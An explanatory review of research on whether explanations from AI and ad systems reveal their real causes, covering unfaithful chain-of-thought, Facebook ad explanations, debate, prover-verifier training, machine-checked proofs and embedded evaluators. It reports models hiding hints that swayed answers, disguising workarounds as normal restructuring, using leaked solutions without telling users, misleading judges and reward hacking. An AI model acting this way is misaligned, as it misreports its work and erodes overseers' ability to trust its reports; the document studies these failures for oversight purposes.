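People noticed contradictions and made-up details much more often than they noticed missing steps. A contradiction is visible in the text, but to notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there. The law students who read about the bail program had the same difficulty with facts that its explanation left out. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

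Their participants had an advantage over ordinary readers, because the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Those who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who saw an intact explanation (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed one gave it an average of 1.99. Noticing the flaw may not have caused the distrust, since people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors.

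Missing steps were also the most common flaw in untampered explanations written by six AI models. Another AI model, whose judgements largely matched those of human checkers, flagged missing steps in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the explanations. Training on approval would produce this pattern if it removed the flaws that raters notice and left the rest. The pattern could also arise because a short explanation has to leave something out, and the study did not compare models before and after such training.

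Park and colleagues also varied the wording. When explanations used cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps", 50.4 percent of people reported an error, compared with 40.5 percent when they used phrases such as "without doubt". The wording did not significantly affect people's trust in the system or their agreement with its verdict. The error-reporting figures seem to include people who saw intact explanations, because the average for flawed ones alone is about 58 percent. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident wording probably did hide some real flaws.

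*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI responses in an experiment with 304 people. Detailed responses with moderate confidence changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. A model trained on people's reactions might therefore learn to use a measured, well-documented tone, which readers would find harder to recognise as a warning sign than strong confidence.

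### Explanations that people barely read

People can't notice a missing step in an explanation they haven't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict from student records who would drop out of university. The 283 people in the analysis made their own choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then decided again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw highlighting, a bar chart or text showing which facts had counted most towards the suggestion.

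When people disagreed with the AI system, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, roughly what they would have achieved by always following the AI system, which was 73 percent accurate.

Text explanations had the most striking effect on people with no experience of AI. They switched in 76.7 percent of cases when the AI system was right and in 73.3 percent when it was wrong. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. The text contained the same information as the highlighting, which had no significant effect on switching, so the form of the explanation seems to have mattered. The figures for wrong suggestions come from few cases, because the AI system was wrong on only 4 of the 15 students, and Spillner and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

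The experiment was originally meant to compare the formats. To check that people were reading, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of the people shown it did not follow it. In 45 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI system's suggestion and explanation. Quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, so these people were not simply clicking through.

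In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI system agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on their second decision when the system agreed with them as when it didn't. If a person and the system make the same mistake, the person may not read an explanation that would expose it.

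## Observations of systems in public use

Careful reading protects people only from flaws that are visible in the text. To find out whether an account leaves out the real cause of a decision, an investigator must know that cause from another source. Researchers have checked two kinds of accounts from released systems in this way: the reasoning traces of language models, and Facebook's explanations of why a user is seeing an advertisement.

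### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers cannot simply look inside a language model to see why it gave an answer, so they add a possible cause and test its effect. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question, and the model picks B. They then ask again, adding a hint that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now picks D, the hint probably caused the change. If the model justifies D in its reasoning trace without mentioning the professor, the researchers count the trace as unfaithful.

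*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models acknowledge hints that influence their answers, using six types of hints, including a user's opinion and leaked grading code. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces that omitted the hint's influence tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

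Young then ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six types of hint. Individual models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the hints that changed their answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5 percent).

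The measured rate at which traces acknowledge a hint depends heavily on who or what decides whether they do. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies, and the difference between 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9 percent for a newer DeepSeek model does not establish that traces have become much more honest.

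A model can also score lower on the test for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Suppose that adding any sentence makes a model change its answer to 6 questions in 100, and that 2 of the new answers happen to be the hinted option. If the hint itself changes another 8 answers and the model acknowledges it every time, the test records 8 acknowledgments in 10 changes to the hinted option, a rate of 80 percent, although the model has left nothing out.

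Traces can be unfaithful even without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. If it gives different reasons each time, those reasons probably didn't decide the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

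### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish some of their own measurements in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the trace and judges whether a hint or a similar change influenced the answer. Judging this was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote almost nothing.

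In two of the tests, the difference remained even when the traces were long. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the traces contained an "independent-looking rationale", in the card's words. In one of these tests, on health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's did, so a reader would have been better informed than before by the answers alone but worse informed by the traces alone.

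Young found a gap in the other direction: a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter than traces and leave out most of their content. The percentages fit both explanations because they measure how often the hint goes unmentioned, not why. OpenAI is more cautious about a similar case. When given coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as normal restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described them as bypassing a constraint. The card notes that this is not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment.

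Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, defines "unfaithful thinking" as content in the reasoning trace that would be an important surprise to someone who had seen only the final output. By this measure, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than two other recent models. The measure compares the trace with the output but doesn't check either against what caused the answer, so a false reason that appears in both would not count as unfaithful.

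Another of Anthropic's tests does involve a known cause. The researchers gave the model coding tasks whose solutions had been left in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. This result covers only the final message, so the trace may still have revealed where the solution came from.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. None of them reported a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differed too much for direct comparison. Davies and Bearman argue that a full set is necessary because a trace can be unfaithful in three ways, and no single test detects them all:

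| What is wrong with the trace | How to test for it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that was already settled | Plant a hint | The hint changes the answer, but the trace omits it |
| Writing it helps the model, but the text doesn't reflect the calculation | Remove or alter steps | The answer doesn't change as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace | The model gets more answers wrong |

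*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies the test in the middle row to 16 models, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. The tasks were solving mathematics problems and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the sentences were necessary for the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. An unnecessary sentence can still be accurate, since a model may recognise an angry review at once and then correctly describe what makes it angry.

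### Is the trace an explanation at all?

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that people misunderstand what a trace is for. A language model produces each token from the whole text so far, adds it to the text, and starts again from the longer text. Nothing else carries over from one round to the next, so the trace is the only place the model can store intermediate results.

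Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You would write down whatever you needed to continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, but not every calculation. Someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

Their mathematical example is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number after the first depends on all the earlier ones. For instance, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes one number at a time needs the first five to reach 42, but the list doesn't show how it multiplied and added them. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and the program would still arrive at 42, but a reader who assumed it had calculated with the numbers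 as written would be wrong about every step.

The example proves that a text can be necessary for a calculation without explaining it. It doesn't show that language models use private codes, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The hint tests support the claim that traces are unreliable, since the best model in Young's study acknowledged nine out of ten hints. They don't support the stronger claim by Levy and colleagues, who say without qualification that traces are not faithful explanations.

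#### Traces as evidence

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that a chain-of-thought (CoT) trace is a tool rather than a report, but argues that it can still be good evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were numbers rather than one of four options, so the model was unlikely to guess them. If it got one right after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

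METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too difficult for the model to use without writing out some reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the trace may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, because a trace passes if it contains the right steps, even if it attributes them to a dream.

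When the clues were easy, models often failed to mention using them, but their use could still be detected from the trace. METR gave another model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. The second model caught 99.3 percent of the runs that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. The omissions were therefore less of an obstacle to detection than the hint tests suggest, at least for a reader who knows what to look for.

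These error rates would matter more if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 traces involved a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of them and about 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often.

The strongest part of METR's argument applies only to tasks a model can't do without the trace, and newer models can do more without it. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no trace "is greatly expanded". Astra's short and empty traces fit this. So a 2025 result about what models had to write down may cover fewer of the tasks people give models now.

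#### Summaries shown to users

Most users of commercial models can't inspect the reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic show a summary instead. Davies and Bearman say developers hold back the original because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

A summary adds another step between the cause of an answer and the person who wants to know it. If a hint is missing from the summary, an outside researcher who sees only the summary can't tell whether it was in the trace. An accurate summary can also mislead if the trace was unfaithful. Palod and colleagues compared readers of summaries with readers of full traces but didn't test whether the summaries hid anything.

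### Why users see an advertisement

Facebook began offering explanations of its advertisements in 2014, under the heading "Why am I seeing this ad?" A user who clicks on it gets one reason why that advertisement was shown. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked these explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They wrote a browser extension that collected the advertisements volunteers saw, along with the explanations. They then bought advertisements and aimed them at those volunteers. Since they had chosen the targeting, they knew what a complete explanation would contain.

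The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Each named at most one of the characteristics the researchers had selected, however many there were. Oana Goga, one of the researchers, wrote in Asia Times that when the team targeted people individually by email address, the explanations did not mention it. The explanations also included a statement that there might be other reasons, such as the user's location. Quartz noted that this statement appeared even when the researchers had not specified a location.

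The explanation seemed to mention the characteristic that most users shared, although the researchers inferred this rule from examples and could not confirm it. If they were right, an advertiser could exploit this rule. Suppose a company wants to reach 10,000 people interested in a particular illness and adds the condition that they use a mobile phone. If 98 percent of them do, the company loses only 200 people, and the explanation truthfully mentions phones but leaves out the illness, which the user would most want to know about.

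The audit showed that advertisers could do this, but it did not establish whether any had, or why Facebook designed the explanations as it did. The company may have wanted to keep them short or to avoid making people uneasy. According to Quartz, people would rather read that they were loyal to a brand than see their exact purchases listed, though they also wanted explanations to be specific. In response to the concern about dishonest advertisers, Facebook said it aimed to catch them when it reviewed advertisements before publication.

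These results describe Facebook as it was in 2018. *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022), co-written by some of the same researchers, cites the earlier finding that explanations showed only one characteristic. In its own check, the explanations "correctly reflected our targeting parameters", so they no longer seem incomplete in this respect.

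In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova collected advertisements and their explanations from 201 Facebook users for *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024). Most explanations for plainly local advertisements did not mention local targeting. For example, an advertisement for a nearby dentist might come with the explanation that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. Some participants had asked to see fewer advertisements about parenting or weight control. Their requests made no significant difference, and the explanations did not help them understand why.

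Castleman and Korolova suspect the cause is a change in how Meta, Facebook's parent company, selects audiences. Advertisers no longer have to specify whom they want to reach, because an AI system can work this out from what people have bought, browsed and clicked on. An explanation can then list every choice the advertiser made and still leave out why this user was selected. Castleman and Korolova did not buy the advertisements they studied, so they had to infer the mismatch from the content. Repeating the 2018 method would not fully solve this problem, because an auditor who bought the advertisement would still know only what she had asked for, not why the system chose a particular person.

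## Tests of ways to protect the observer

The researchers who bought their own Facebook advertisements could show that explanations were incomplete because they had chosen the targeting themselves. A loan applicant who pays off the debts and applies again also creates evidence that the bank did not select. Proposals for protecting observers differ mainly in whether they provide evidence that the system does not select.

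### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI system's answer. They count a decision as improved when the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. The AI system draws a path as evidence that there is a way through. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall, and the system does not choose where the walls are.

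A system that judges whether a film review is positive can highlight the words that influenced it, but its judgment is still much harder to check than the answer to a factual question. In Fok and Weld's invented review, the highlighted phrases praise the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The system's verdict is wrong even if the highlights accurately show which words influenced it. To discover the error, a person has to read the whole review, as they would have done without the system. Highlighting works better for a question such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the answer.

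If people can easily and reliably check an AI system's answers, even an inaccurate system is useful. Suppose a person labels 80 percent of images correctly and an AI system only 10 percent. A person who could always recognise the system's right answers would accept those, label the rest alone, and get 82 percent right overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where verification was possible, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the system's recommendations and confidence scores. Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, already knowing the outcomes, so this is not an independent test. They also accept that an explanation can sometimes help by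 exposing a gross error, as when a system bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung.

The theory must be applied more carefully when the system may be steering people. Fok and Weld imagine asking someone which of a maze's three exits is nearest. One drawn path can't settle this, but they predict that people would do well if they saw the shortest path to each exit. A system steering someone to the farthest exit could add needless loops to the other two paths. No path would cross a wall, so the person would have to search the maze to notice the trick.

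Verification also helps with only one kind of question, whether the system's answer is good. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since a path through a maze is good however the system found it. But a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused needs a faithful explanation.

### Debate before a judge

For most questions, an observer can't check the answer just by looking. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who could be a person or a weaker AI model. Each side then has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out, so neither controls what the judge sees. Debate goes further than two-sided explanations because each side can also reply to the other.

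Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that debate had no consistent advantage over judges answering alone, unless the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

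*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges with a single AI adviser agreed with it more often when it was stronger. This made them less accurate, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The paper also describes a study in which the best alternative to debate was a pair of separate arguments, one for each answer. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come simply from hearing both sides.

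Two later experiments used human judges to compare debate with a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of their judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

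| Experiment | Format | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, the ten-point difference between the final figures was significant. Single advisers also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

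The gain in the newer experiment looks larger, but it is weaker evidence. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would make them right half the time, and the debate group happened to start well below that. If debate had only made everyone forget their first opinion and guess, the group's score would still have risen to 50 percent. The published percentages fit 53 correct judgements out of 92 (57.6 percent) after debate and 39 out of 80 after a single adviser. With groups of that size, the debate group's final score is not significantly better than guessing, and the gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The rise within the debate group is significant, though (p = 0.028).

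More confident judges were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate about the question they answered, including those who later discussed it in groups. Of these judges, 61 percent were right, and the figure rose to 74 percent among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

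Developers would also like to use AI judges, since people can't read millions of debates. Results with these judges were inconsistent. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 percent.

#### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater being able to point out the other side's mistake. A dishonest debater can sometimes prevent this by building an argument with so many parts that neither side can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

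Suppose the dishonest debater says that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that some claim is false without knowing which. If it has to pick one claim to challenge, it will almost always pick a true one, and the judge will see the challenge fail. In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the fast test. The problem is serious when no such shortcut exists or the judge couldn't follow it.

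Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 99.9 percent. The prover doesn't know where the false claim is either, so it can't reliably pick one that the estimator has misjudged, and hiding a flaw from everyone, including itself, is no longer a winning strategy.

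Small errors remain a problem. If 1,000 independent claims each have a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37 percent, so a tiny error in each estimate can completely change the conclusion. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that such errors don't matter. It is an open question how many of the arguments people care about are stable. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes. They suggested that a varied jury might make this harder.

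### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. They use "legible" to mean easy to check, which is close to what Fok and Weld call "verifiable".

The method uses a small model, the verifier, and two kinds of larger model. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns them for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier then trains on both provers' new solutions, including the most persuasive errors the sneaky prover has found so far, and the cycle repeats.

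When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check. In the full game, the helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people who had little time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately.

The verifier trained with an answer key that neither prover could influence, so it could learn from each new trick. The people had no such training, and the sneaky prover got better at misleading them. The method helps readers who know that a solution comes from a helpful prover, but it may leave those who don't know which kind of prover wrote it worse off than before.

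The method is also limited because it needs an answer key, which exists for school mathematics but often not for the questions people most need help with. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few known answers or none.

Related training has since had both good and bad effects. Carro and colleagues report that in one 2026 study, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, training through debate led to less *reward hacking* than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

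### Proofs that a machine checks

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so confident wording and sensible-looking detail don't affect the result. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a checker is a small program that people have verified, so it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. If a language model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

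When a program can check a proof, the observer doesn't have to follow the argument. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof language Lean. The proof took 11 days to write and is 13 million lines long, far more than a mathematician could read carefully. Anthropic ran it through Lean's checker and used a separate program to confirm that the theorem Claude had proved matched the statement in Lean's main public library.

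That second check is necessary because a proof checker can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. This is easy to settle for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries, but it is harder for software. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A useless program that always returns an empty list would have a valid proof, because an empty list is in order. The programmer should also have asked for a proof that the output contains the same items as the input.

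#### The 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger project of this kind with the company Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs apply to the compiled code that a computer runs. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

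The project started from *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't rule out a crash, because nobody can try every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs will finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code).

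A user of one of these libraries can rely on that result without trusting Claude. But an encryption library could send its secret key to a stranger without crashing, and the theorem would still hold unless one of the programmers' checks covered this. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach. They apply to a mathematical model of a processor and the Linux operating system, so somebody has to judge whether real machines behave like the model.

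This project took its tests from OSS-Fuzz, an existing Google project, so Claude was not free to choose an easy property and prove that instead. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case with less protection. An engineer at Anthropic had a Claude model translate a piece of software into Lean, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method very good at finding them, but they warn that a proof covers only the model of the software and the *specification* (the exact statement of what the software should do) that went into it. If an AI system writes those as well, it again chooses part of the evidence, and a person has to read them closely to find out whether anything is missing.

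### Evaluators with inside access

Nobody can write a specification for every question about an AI company's models, such as whether they behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Outside evaluators used to work mostly on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is insufficient. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. Others depend on how well the company monitors its models. A model may also recognise a test and behave well because it is being tested.

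Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the news site InternetUA that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

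METR's work soon showed what such access can reveal. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the report's private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

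Readers outside Anthropic can't check this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

Because of that list, readers at least know that something is missing. But they can't take the gaps as a sign of bad news, as the suspicious office manager does with a missing fault log. Anthropic says it removed information that could help other AI developers, and it would have that reason whether the evidence was reassuring or alarming.

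A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement if METR has less reason to mislead people, which depends partly on who pays evaluators. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that there was no settled system for funding them.

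#### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within it.

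Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but judges that it doesn't meet this promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with staff because outsiders learn from them what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

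The rules for Apollo Research allow its team to speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

OpenAI can also ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's team can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the employee said.
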